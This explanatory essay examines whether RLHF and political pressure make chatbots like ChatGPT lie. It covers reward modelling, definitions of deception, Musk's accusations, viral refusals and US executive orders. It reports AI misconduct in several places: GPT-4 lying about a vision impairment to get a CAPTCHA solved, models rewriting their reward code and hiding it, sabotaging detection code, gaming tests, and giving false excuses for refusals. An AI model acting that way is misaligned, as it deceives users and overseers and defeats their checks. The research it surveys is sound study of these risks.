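# Does OpenAI train its models to lie? Political correctness, human feedback and truthfulness

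## How human feedback trains a chatbot, and what would count as lying

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and writes new text one word or part of a word at a time. Since December 2022 Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, has accused the company of training its models to be politically correct and therefore to lie, and others have joined him. AI researchers make a related charge that does not assume a political motive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI presented as crucial to ChatGPT's success, trains a model to give answers that people prefer, and people sometimes prefer a false answer.

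Both charges concern the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. They also depend on what it means for a language model to say something false, and "lie" is an awkward word to apply to a program.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A chatbot is first trained only to predict text. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large base model from Meta that received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model might well continue with one about the capital of Germany, since one quiz question often follows another.

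This stage is not designed to make the model truthful, and a base model picks up misconceptions along with everything else people write. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) observed in *Truthful AI* that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would repeat the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Later training could therefore make a model more truthful as well as less.

All training after the base model is called post-training. Most companies first followed a three-step pattern from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

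The first is imitation. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write model answers to prompts. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors made up others. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The model was still learning to predict text, but after this training it answered questions instead of continuing them.

In the second step, the contractors acted as raters, ranking between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The preference data covered 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned from this data to score any answer, giving higher scores to answers the raters would probably like more. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time.

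The third step is reinforcement learning. The model from step one generated answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads the answers at this point. The reward model is an imperfect substitute for the raters, so a model optimized hard enough for its scores will produce text that scores well for reasons no rater had in mind. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score, which grows larger the further the model moves from the step-one version.

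Ouyang and colleagues reported gains in truthfulness on their tests. They specified that the procedure fits a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers, rather than to human values in general.

### What the reward measures

The reward model usually rests on a rule for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a positive strength. The chance that A beats B is then A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is the exponential of a reward r, the rule becomes

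P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs.

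The reward therefore doesn't score truth separately. If raters pick one of two answers 73 times in 100, that answer's reward is about 1 higher than the other's, whether it is true or false.

The reinforcement learning step then looks for the model with the highest average reward, less the penalty for drifting. In the idealised case this problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write in the form

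π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained model's probability for an answer is therefore proportional to the starting probability times exp(βr). For InstructGPT, the starting model is the base model after it had learned by imitation.

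Researchers use the symbol β in two opposite ways. Ouyang and colleagues, in the InstructGPT paper, and Lambert multiply the penalty by β, so a large β keeps the model close to where it began. Shapira and colleagues use β for optimisation pressure, so a large value pushes the model harder towards high rewards. Here β always means optimisation pressure, which is the inverse of InstructGPT's β.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B's reward is higher by 1. If β is 0, nothing changes. B's share rises to 23% when β is 1, 45% when it is 2, and 86% when it is 4. A reward lead of 1 means that raters chose B 73% of the time. When β is high enough, the model gives nearly everyone the answer most raters preferred instead of matching the split among raters. The formula also implies that an answer with no chance at the start has none at the end,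 because this kind of training only reweights what the model could already write. Real algorithms approximate this solution but don't reach it exactly.

### How post-training has changed since 2022

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three: human feedback, answers that a program can verify, and rubrics that an AI judge applies.

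Verification suits mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with the known solution, while rubrics are used for other tasks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of written criteria for judging answers to a given prompt. A judge, often another language model, scores the answer on each criterion, and the weighted sum becomes the reward. In the same terms, a constitution is a set of criteria that applies to every prompt. The AI company Anthropic pioneered the use of constitutions by having a model, instead of a human rater, decide which of two answers better fits a written principle.

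None of this automatically rewards truth. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten criteria include listing exactly five artefacts, covering different cultures, conveying a sense of mystery and using engaging language. One criterion mentions accuracy in passing, but none requires the artefacts to exist.

Training has shifted a long way from human feedback towards AI feedback. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 with a published training recipe, was trained on about a million examples to imitate, about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. AI models made most of the judgements that human raters would once have made. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, while AI-made data is consistent but biased, with systematic side effects across the whole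 dataset. Companies still pay for human comparisons, and many regard them as a competitive advantage.

For the dispute about OpenAI, the most important difference between the kinds of reward is where each can be used. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models that learn from preferences apply almost anywhere but are opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Few political questions have such an outcome, so the judgement of a person or a model probably still decides which answers earn reward. Outsiders can't confirm the details, because the leading companies have not published full accounts of their training. Lambert does record that OpenAI has trained its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, to consult written policies. InstructGPT is best read as an account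 of the method that ChatGPT's present training developed from.

### One question, five answers

*Truthful AI*, whose authors worked mostly at Oxford, with one at OpenAI, provides definitions that help assess the accusation. It calls a system truthful if everything the system states is true, honest if the system believes everything it states, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. Honesty is much harder to check than truthfulness because it requires comparing statements with something inside the model rather than with the world. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness because they saw no way to infer what their model believed.

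The charge that a chatbot "lies" covers at least five different things. Whether coal or nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity is a somewhat political question, but the answer is clearly coal, by a very wide margin. Someone might call any of the following five replies to that question lying.

| Kind | The reply | What puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Nuclear power." | The model represents nuclear power as the deadlier of the two. It is mistaken. |
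| Lie | "Nuclear power." | The model represents coal as deadlier, and gives the other answer so that the user will believe it. |
| Indifference to truth | "Coal, by a factor of 212, according to a 2014 study from Geneva." | The number and the study are inventions. They appear because precise, sourced answers go down well. |
| Evasion | "Both have risks and benefits, and people hold strong views about them." | The model could have answered directly. |
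| Political slant | "Coal, though nuclear waste stays dangerous for millennia and Chernobyl emptied a city." | Every clause is true. Across many questions, the caveats always favour the same side. |

The first two replies are identical, so a transcript of a chatbot saying something false cannot show that it lied. Evidence of a lie has to come from what the model represents as true.

The third kind is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. For Frankfurt, a liar keeps track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. The reply about coal gets the main point right, but it would have read much the same if the facts had been different. Evans and colleagues suggest a test along these lines, which is to imagine many nearby worlds in which the facts vary and ask whether the statement changes with the facts or only with what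 benefits the speaker. Researchers measure a related idea with what they call the Bullshit Index.

A fact-checker would find nothing to mark wrong in an evasive answer. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that makes no statements perfectly satisfies the definitions of truthfulness and honesty, so they want developers to aim for usefulness too. A single answer can't establish slant. The reply in the table might be a fair caveat, and only the pattern over many questions, including ones with the politics reversed, would show a lean.

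A borderline case would be a reply that said only "Nuclear power caused the Chernobyl disaster," which is true but would leave most readers with the wrong answer. Philosophers call this paltering. Evans and colleagues count avoiding it as part of "broad" truthfulness, but leave it out of the narrower standard they propose to enforce because it is too hard to specify.

Given these distinctions, a critic who shows that ChatGPT leans left has not yet shown that it says anything false, let alone that it lies. Its defenders also can't answer a complaint about evasion just by showing that all its sentences are accurate.

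### Whether a model can lie at all

Some people object to using the word "lie" here. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that lying, on the traditional account, requires a belief, an intention and the capacity to assert something, and that it is highly controversial whether even the best models have any of the three.

Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, agreed with critics that the models are "fancy matrix arithmetic" without intent, but still thought a blunt warning that they lie would protect more people than a lecture on terminology. That is reasonable as a warning, but it does little to support the accusation that OpenAI trains its models to lie. Willison's examples are mostly things the model made up, such as the contents of web pages it had never seen, and Willison regarded flattery and similar failings as bugs that nobody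 knew how to fix.

Other researchers define lying in ways that don't require the speaker to have a mind. Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They argue that the harm is the same whether or not the system believes what it says. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calls an output deceptive if it conveys the opposite of a truth available to the model and if misleading a trusting reader helps the model carry out its instructions. *AI Deception* (2023) emphasises the false beliefs that people end up with, which are easier to observe than a model's own beliefs. These definitions are workable, but they imply less blame than the everyday word "lie". If raters like a falsehood and training makes it common, the result comes close to a "lie"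 in Evans and colleagues' sense, even if nobody at the company wanted it.

The remaining option is to keep belief in the definition of lying and test what the model believes. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes lying, in which the model knows the true answer, from hallucination, in which it doesn't and makes something up. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a model as holding a belief when its answers to several related questions agree, and finds that larger models' answers agree more often.

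The most direct evidence on whether language models have beliefs comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases, in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all of a model's responses to a case with a single number representing its degree of belief. For the most capable models, the number inferred from some responses ranked the others correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. The result makes "the model believes X" a testable statement, though it may not carry over to vaguer political claims, because every unknown in the study had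 only two possible values.

A sceptic can still reply that such beliefs are hard to pin down. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that they change easily with context, and that models readily start playing a role when given a description of a situation. It is hard to tell from outside whether a model has changed its belief, is playing a role, or is trying to mislead.

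Intention is the harder part of lying to establish. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses the best-known case, which comes from safety tests that OpenAI described in its GPT-4 technical report. GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. This looks very much like a lie in the ordinary sense, although the goal behind it came from the testers.

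The lies discussed so far are the model's, but Musk's accusation is against a company. Evans and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false, and we might say that the company has lied even though the spokesperson has not. They also describe how training could produce such a spokesperson. If training rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood, a model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. It would then pass every test of honesty, and whether OpenAI had lied would depend on what its staff knew and intended.

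## The accusation that political correctness makes a model lie

The accusation began as a reply on Twitter. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained there about people who coaxed racist and sexist answers out of the company's models and then took offence at them, as Fortune (2023) reported. Musk answered on 16 December: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly." ("Woke" is a mostly hostile word for left-wing attitudes to race, sex and similar subjects.)

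The post contained no example of a lie. It equated a political attitude with dishonesty, and the examples people have offered since are mostly attempts to justify equating the two.

### The examples that went viral

The first well-known case came about a week later, when Alex Epstein, who wrote *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels*, asked ChatGPT for a ten-paragraph argument for using more fossil fuels to increase human happiness. According to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, ChatGPT replied that it could not write one because promoting fossil fuels went against its programming, and that fossil fuels harm the environment and contribute to climate change. Epstein posted a screenshot, said that ChatGPT now prohibited arguments for fossil fuels, and asked Altman why. Musk commented, "There is great danger in training an AI to lie."

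Epstein had documented an evasion. ChatGPT declined to argue a side, but its remarks about the climate were true. As evidence that ChatGPT used to be more forthcoming, Epstein also posted its answer to a similar request from some weeks earlier. That answer claimed there was no concrete evidence that human activity is the main cause of climate change, and that others had greatly exaggerated the possible consequences. The first claim is false, so the answer Epstein preferred was the less truthful of the two.

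ChatGPT's refusal was also inconsistent. A writer at the blog Chicago Boyz gave it Epstein's exact request a couple of days later and got a decent essay on the benefits of fossil fuels. In a later post, *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels*, the blogger reported that ChatGPT refused the same request. When asked what the best argument would be if somebody else were to make one, it listed ten points, including affordability, reliability and energy density, though one of the ten, that supplies are finite, is an argument against fossil fuels. This is fairly good evidence that the model could produce the arguments but sometimes withheld them, and weak evidence that it followed a fixed rule.

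The refusal in that later post contains something close to a falsehood. ChatGPT said that an argument for fossil fuels as a source of happiness "goes against scientific consensus". Scientists agree that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, but there is no scientific consensus that cheap energy has failed to make people better off. ChatGPT presented a judgement about harms and benefits as settled science, which is the kind of evidence Musk would need to support his complaint.

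In February 2023, users found that ChatGPT would not write a poem praising Donald Trump, saying it could only give "neutral and informative answers", but would write one praising Joe Biden (Fortune, 2023). This is a better example than Epstein's because the two requests differ only in the politician's name. It suggests slant in what the model agrees to do, and the Biden poem also shows that ChatGPT's stated reason for refusing was untrue. But a chatbot can answer the same request differently from one attempt to the next, as the fossil fuel requests showed, so establishing a difference would require repeating both requests many times.

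The Daily Beast's *Why 'Woke' Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* traces the most famous example to a journalist at the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, who posted that, according to ChatGPT, uttering a racial slur is never morally permissible, even in a hypothetical case where it would save the world from nuclear devastation. The Washington Times (2023) listed this answer alongside refusals to present one side of disputes over climate change and gender identity.

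The slur answer is a moral judgement, so there is no factual record to check it against, even though most people would find it absurd. It would be a lie only if the model's other answers showed that it ranked a nuclear explosion as worse than an offensive word. That seems quite likely, and a few dozen differently worded questions could have tested it, but the viral post showed only one conversation.

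### From a complaint to a safety theory

Musk gave the fullest early version of this accusation to the Fox News host Tucker Carlson in April 2023. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson He’ll Launch ChatGPT Rival* quotes him as worrying that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct", which he called "simply another way of saying untruthful things". He said that training an AI to be deceptive was a path to dystopia. He proposed an alternative, TruthGPT, a "maximum truth seeking AI" that would try to understand the nature of the universe. He argued that such a system would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because humans are an interesting part of the universe.

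Musk had a commercial interest in making this accusation. He co-chaired OpenAI's board at its founding in 2015 and left it in 2018. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reports that he had set up a company, X.AI, in Nevada more than a month before the interview. That company, xAI, later built the chatbot Grok. His tone had also changed quickly. According to the same article, in the days after ChatGPT's release he called it "scary good" and complained that the news media were neglecting it because it was "not a far left cause". None of this makes the charge wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from somebody else.

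AI researchers objected at the time to the link between truth and politics more than to the concern about truth. *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (Zahn, 2023), an ABC News article, reports several of their reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed with Musk that unreliable AI is a safety risk, but thought it was a mistake to tie the problem to political correctness, because anyone who wants to be credible about truth has to keep it separate from politics. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said of Musk, "I think what he means by 'truth' is 'agrees with me.'"

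Musk has kept to the theory since. *Musk Reiterates Concerns ‘Extremely Dangerous’ Approach to AI* (Perkins, 2024) reports that he warned at a Paris technology conference in May 2024 that large technology companies might put political correctness ahead of truth, and that he still called this a "major concern" that September. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a politically correct AI "says things that it doesn't believe", and that programming it to lie, or giving it "axioms that are incompatible", could make it "go insane and do terrible things".

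Musk repeated the point to the biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview released on 20 October 2026. In the edited Chinese translation Huxiu published as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he says truth-seeking and curiosity are the most important principles for making AI safe, and argues that a developer who forces a model to accept two contradictory claims as true will drive it into something like a split mind.

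The later statements are more careful than the 2022 post. "Says things that it doesn't believe" is nearly the ordinary definition of a lie, and researchers can test the claim.

### The argument in four premises

Musk has not set the argument out step by step, but his statements and the conservatives' examples fit together as follows:

1. OpenAI's staff and raters decide which answers earn reward.
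2. On some subjects they reward the acceptable answer over the accurate one.
3. A model that learns from those rewards will state things it represents as false, or hide things it represents as true.
4. Deceit that a model learns on those subjects will spread to others, including ones where it is dangerous.

At its strongest, this argument would apply even if the staff meant well and sincerely believed that blunt answers on some subjects do harm, and the raters were following reasonable instructions about courtesy. If its last premise holds, a handful of taboos would be enough to damage a model's honesty in general, which is why Musk can call the matter deadly even though the examples are about poems and essays.

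OpenAI acknowledged in the InstructGPT paper that the company and its raters control the reward, so this part of the accusation is the easiest to support. It is less clear how much of ChatGPT's politics comes from their choices. Kathleen Carley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described to Zahn the view that most of the text such models learn from leans left. If the base model already had that lean, OpenAI may be at fault for leaving it there, which is less serious than training it in.

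Showing that raters prefer acceptable answers to accurate ones would require preference data, ideally pairs of true and false answers in which raters picked the false one because of its politics. Written instructions telling raters to do so would also be strong evidence, as would a reward model that consistently scored the false answers higher. Screenshots of ChatGPT's replies are a poor substitute because they show what the model does but not which reward caused it. A refusal to write a poem praising Trump doesn't show a preference for acceptability over accuracy, since the refusal is no less accurate than the poem would be.

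Outsiders can examine whether the model misstates or hides what it represents as true. The reworded fossil fuel request tested this crudely, and it supports the part of the premise about hiding things. To support the part about false statements, a researcher would need to find that a model gives one answer to a politically charged question but acts on the opposite answer when the same fact comes up in a bet or a forecast. Smolin and Wilder's method of inferring a model's beliefs from many kinds of response could in principle detect such a mismatch. A model that had come to believe the falsehood, like the sincere spokesperson in Evans and colleagues' example, would show no such mismatch.

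### Whether trained deceit spreads

Musk usually supports the last premise with the story of HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He told Patel that HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith, an alien object, without letting them know about it, so it concluded that it had to take them there dead. Musk's lesson is that nobody should make an AI lie. *2001*, an online study of computers in film, notes that the film's 1984 sequel gives much the same explanation. In the sequel, HAL's creator says that HAL "was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie" and that it did not know how.

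The machine in the story breaks down because it cannot lie, but present language models produce false statements fluently. They learn from text that contradicts itself on nearly every subject. Contradictory axioms would ruin a system that worked by formal proof, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, but a language model does not derive its answers from axioms. So Musk's claim that incompatible beliefs would drive a model insane has little support, at least if he means it literally.

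The claim that bad habits spread has much better support. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole the assistant did not mention. Nothing in the data concerned politics, ethics or the future of humanity. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on such subjects. On eight selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were what they called misaligned. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and advice that would have injured anyone who followed it. On a wider set of questions the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave essentially no such answers.

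Betley and colleagues ran a control experiment that matters a great deal for Musk's argument. They kept the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user openly asked for it to teach a computer security class. The model trained on this version did not start behaving badly. The damage apparently came from training the model to act like an assistant that secretly harms the people it works for, not from the flawed code itself.

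OpenAI's own researchers studied a case closer to false statements. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models on incorrect advice in single fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and found that the models became misaligned on unrelated questions as well. When they mixed good and bad advice, misaligned answers appeared only once the bad advice made up between a quarter and three quarters of the data, depending on the field. Training on a few hundred good examples then undid most of the damage. Both findings weaken the accusation, because politically sensitive falsehoods, if OpenAI rewards any, would be a small part of a very large and mostly accurate body of training.

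In an older experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model from Anthropic on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour. The first task rewarded the model for sycophancy, in this case matching the user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward, which they had never trained it to edit. It rewrote the code to raise its score in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A comparison model that had not been through the series never rewrote the code in 100,000 attempts.

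Political flattery can therefore lead to tampering, but the rate was about 0.14%, even after training that the researchers had designed to produce that progression. The model is also several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it would happen today.

In the most realistic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave an Anthropic model documents that described how to cheat, then let it learn to cheat on programming tasks from the company's real training. The model also began to sabotage other work. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the code about 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF afterwards made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in place on longer programming tasks.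 Changing the instructions during training worked better. If the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the cheating mostly no longer led to other misbehaviour.

Together, these experiments make the fourth premise plausible in a narrower form than Musk gives it. Deceit can spread when a model learns it as deceit, but the same behaviour spreads much less when the training presents it as permitted and open. A chatbot that openly declines to write a partisan essay is therefore probably not learning anything dangerous. It would be more worrying if training rewarded a chatbot for a false excuse, such as claiming that it is always neutral when it will praise one candidate and not the other. None of these researchers trained a model on socially approved falsehoods, so we can only guess how far those would spread.

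Patel raised a different objection with Musk, arguing that the problem was "more general than politics". Most of the computation in training goes into solving problems rather than politics, and a model can earn reward on those problems by deleting the test it was supposed to pass and reporting success. As models get better, people will be less able to catch this. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", since nobody can fool physics. Patel answered that a model could satisfy the laws of physics and still fool people about what it had done. Musk more or less accepted this and said that developers need tools for tracing a deceptive answer to its origin inside the model.

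Another part of their exchange counts against Musk's premise, though neither of them said so. Patel asked why a model that is truthful about physics should have good values, given that the Soviet Union had excellent scientists. Musk answered that physicists in the Soviet Union and Germany must have been very truth-seeking for their work to succeed, and that people stuck in a political system don't necessarily believe in it. If so, a person can repeat official falsehoods for decades and stay rigorous at work. The experiments test whether language models can separate the two as well as people do.

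### How the charge became federal policy

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for the removal of its system.

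The order's examples resemble the viral posts of 2023. In one, a model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. In another, a model told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which is close to the earlier hypothetical about the slur. The pictures are the stronger example, because showing the founders as the wrong race is a factual error, while the answer about misgendering is a moral opinion. The order does not name the companies or offer evidence about what any company's raters rewarded.

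On 11 December 2025, the White House's budget office issued guidance for agencies on carrying out the order, and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies mostly on documents. A company that sells a language model to the government has to provide its acceptable use rules, a summary of how the model works and where it falls short, guidance for users, and a way for them to report answers that break the two principles. Agencies can also ask for more, including the results of bias tests, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and information about post-training. The post-training information could bear on the accusation against OpenAI because it might show what the company rewards, but the guidance does not require companies to publish it.

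Critics can object that the July order is not itself neutral. It names only "diversity, equity and inclusion" as a dogma, and all its examples are complaints from the right. Its two conditions can also conflict. When the facts favour one party, a company that fears losing its contract may prefer a vague, inoffensive answer to an accurate one that looks partisan. That would be the fault Musk complained of, caused by pressure from a government customer. Supporters can fairly reply that a buyer may specify what it wants, that the order does not cover sales to other customers, and that it forbids only judgements that developers add intentionally and that users cannot see. But if a company trains one model for everybody, changes made to satisfy the government may affect its other customers too.

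A second executive order, also from 11 December 2025, gave the Federal Trade Commission 90 days to issue a policy statement on how the national ban on deceptive business practices, which the commission enforces, applies to AI. The statement was to explain when the ban overrides state laws that require companies to alter a model's truthful outputs. The order singles out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, on the ground that it might force models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups.

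The strength of this argument depends on whether a company has to change its model's estimates or only the decisions based on them. Suppose a lender's model estimates that an applicant has a 12% chance of defaulting. If a state made the lender report 8% because of the applicant's race, it would be requiring a false statement. If the state made the lender accept applicants at 12% whom it would otherwise have turned away, only the decision would change, and the estimate would be as accurate as before. Laws against discrimination mostly concern decisions. Also, a policy statement tells people how an agency reads the law but does not have the force of law, so the courts would still have to decide whether federal law overrides any state's rule.

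## The argument that training on approval rewards pleasing falsehoods

Musk's argument holds only if somebody at OpenAI, or among its raters, puts political acceptability ahead of accuracy. Many AI researchers expect training on human ratings to produce falsehoods even if nobody does this, because it rewards approval rather than truth.

### Three goals and a single reward

The blogger Scott Alexander made an early version of this case on Astral Codex Ten in December 2022, the month of Musk's first post. Alexander didn't know what OpenAI had told its raters, but guessed that they aimed to reward clear and helpful answers, reward true ones and penalise offensive ones. Sometimes no answer meets all three goals. In one of Alexander's examples, ChatGPT didn't know the answer to a question and made one up, which sounded more helpful than admitting ignorance. In another, ChatGPT was asked whether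 men are taller than women on average. Most people think it acceptable to say that they are, but the question sounds as if it has an offensive answer, and ChatGPT gave what Alexander called "the inoffensive lie instead of the potentially offensive truth".

The height question is better evidence for Musk's complaint than the fossil fuel essay, because it has a factual answer that anyone can look up. But it comes from only one conversation, so "falsehood" would have been a safer word than "lie".

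Alexander mainly argued that when a company corrects one kind of bad answer at a time, it makes another kind more likely. Punishing unhelpful answers leads to more false ones, and punishing false ones leads to more offensive ones, so careless training just pushes the model "in a circle".

The formula for the trained model shows how this could happen. Suppose a model answers an awkward question with a blunt truth 40% of the time, an inoffensive falsehood 20% and an evasion 40%. If a penalty cuts the weight of one answer to a quarter (at β = 1, by lowering its reward by about 1.4), the other answers gain the lost probability in proportion to their original shares.

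| What raters penalise | Blunt truth | Inoffensive falsehood | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Evasion | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Evasion and bluntness | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Evasion, bluntness and falsehood | 40% | 20% | 40% |

By the third row, the share of falsehoods has risen from 20% to 50%, although no rater has rewarded a falsehood for being false. When the raters also penalise falsehoods, the share returns to 20%.

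The solution is a fourth kind of answer, such as "Men are taller on average, though plenty of women are taller than plenty of men." If the model sometimes writes answers like that, raters can favour them and training will make them common. Alexander thought this was possible, since some people are helpful, truthful and inoffensive at once, but he expected it to take a great many examples. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had needed about 6,000 examples to halve the rate at which a story-writing model produced violent scenes.

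Academic critics have since made a similar complaint about the standard aim of making models "helpful, honest and harmless". Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that these goals conflict and that companies have defined them loosely. Anthropic's researchers, for example, mostly let their raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

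Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also find it unclear how feedback is supposed to make a model truthful. They argue that much of its appeal is that it needs little human input, which leaves people fewer chances to notice factual errors. Their argument seems too strong, since a reward model can learn from the errors people do catch and apply the lesson to other answers. Their better point is that training for honesty can teach a model to sound more honest, by adding phrases like "I'm not sure", without making it any better at knowing when it is wrong.

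### Raters can reward only what they can check

Even raters who cared only about the truth could reward only what looked true to them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) makes this central to its criticism. It divides the method's problems into those that better practice could fix and those that would require a different method. The first group includes tired or hurried raters and pay per example, which encourages people to cut corners. Two problems in the second group are that people judge difficult work badly even with plenty of time, and that a model can exploit the difference between a good answer and one that people rate as good.

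Casper and colleagues illustrate this with a robotic hand that people trained by judging flat images of it. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the viewer, because the raters could not tell the difference. In another study they cite, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed over half of the critical mistakes. A chatbot's confident tone can similarly make a wrong answer look right.

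OpenAI had conceded much of this three months before it released ChatGPT. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) says that RLHF has a "fundamental limitation" because it assumes people can accurately evaluate a model's work. It warns that models might learn to tell evaluators "what they want to hear instead of telling them the truth". OpenAI thought people could still judge its models' work fairly well but would struggle with harder tasks, such as finding every flaw in a large program. That may have been too optimistic even for 2022, because a rater with a few minutes and no special training can't easily check a claim about a drug interaction or a crime statistic.

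Raters' mistakes can also teach a model to say what people believe rather than what is true. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes two rules that a model might learn, "say what is true" and "say what the questioner thinks is true". Both fit the training equally well if the raters mark every answer correctly, but only the second fits perfectly if they mark even one false answer as right and the model knows it is false.

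Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a model learns to say whether computer code is correct, with an engineer's verdicts as feedback. The engineer might judge every training example correctly but miss subtler faults in other code. A model that reports whether the code works and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict would then behave identically throughout training, and would differ only on code with faults the engineer would miss.

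They prove two results. If the engineer's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, then any model that earns the most reward possible in every circumstance will report the engineer's opinion instead of its own. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would in other situations, then training that depends only on the model's answers cannot guarantee an honest model.

The theorem applies only when raters' mistakes are learnable. If a rater clicks the wrong button at random one time in twenty, telling the truth still earns the most reward, but if the rater believes a myth, repeating it earns more every time it comes up. So the theorem is about shared misconceptions, and political misconceptions are often shared.

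Neither result shows how often this happens. The first concerns an ideal model that never misses an available reward, unlike any real system, and the second establishes only that honesty can fail. Still, by this argument, training on approval could produce something close to a lie in the ordinary sense. A model that had learned to predict its raters' judgments would, without being asked to, represent one thing as true and output another.

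### How optimisation turns a mild preference into a habit

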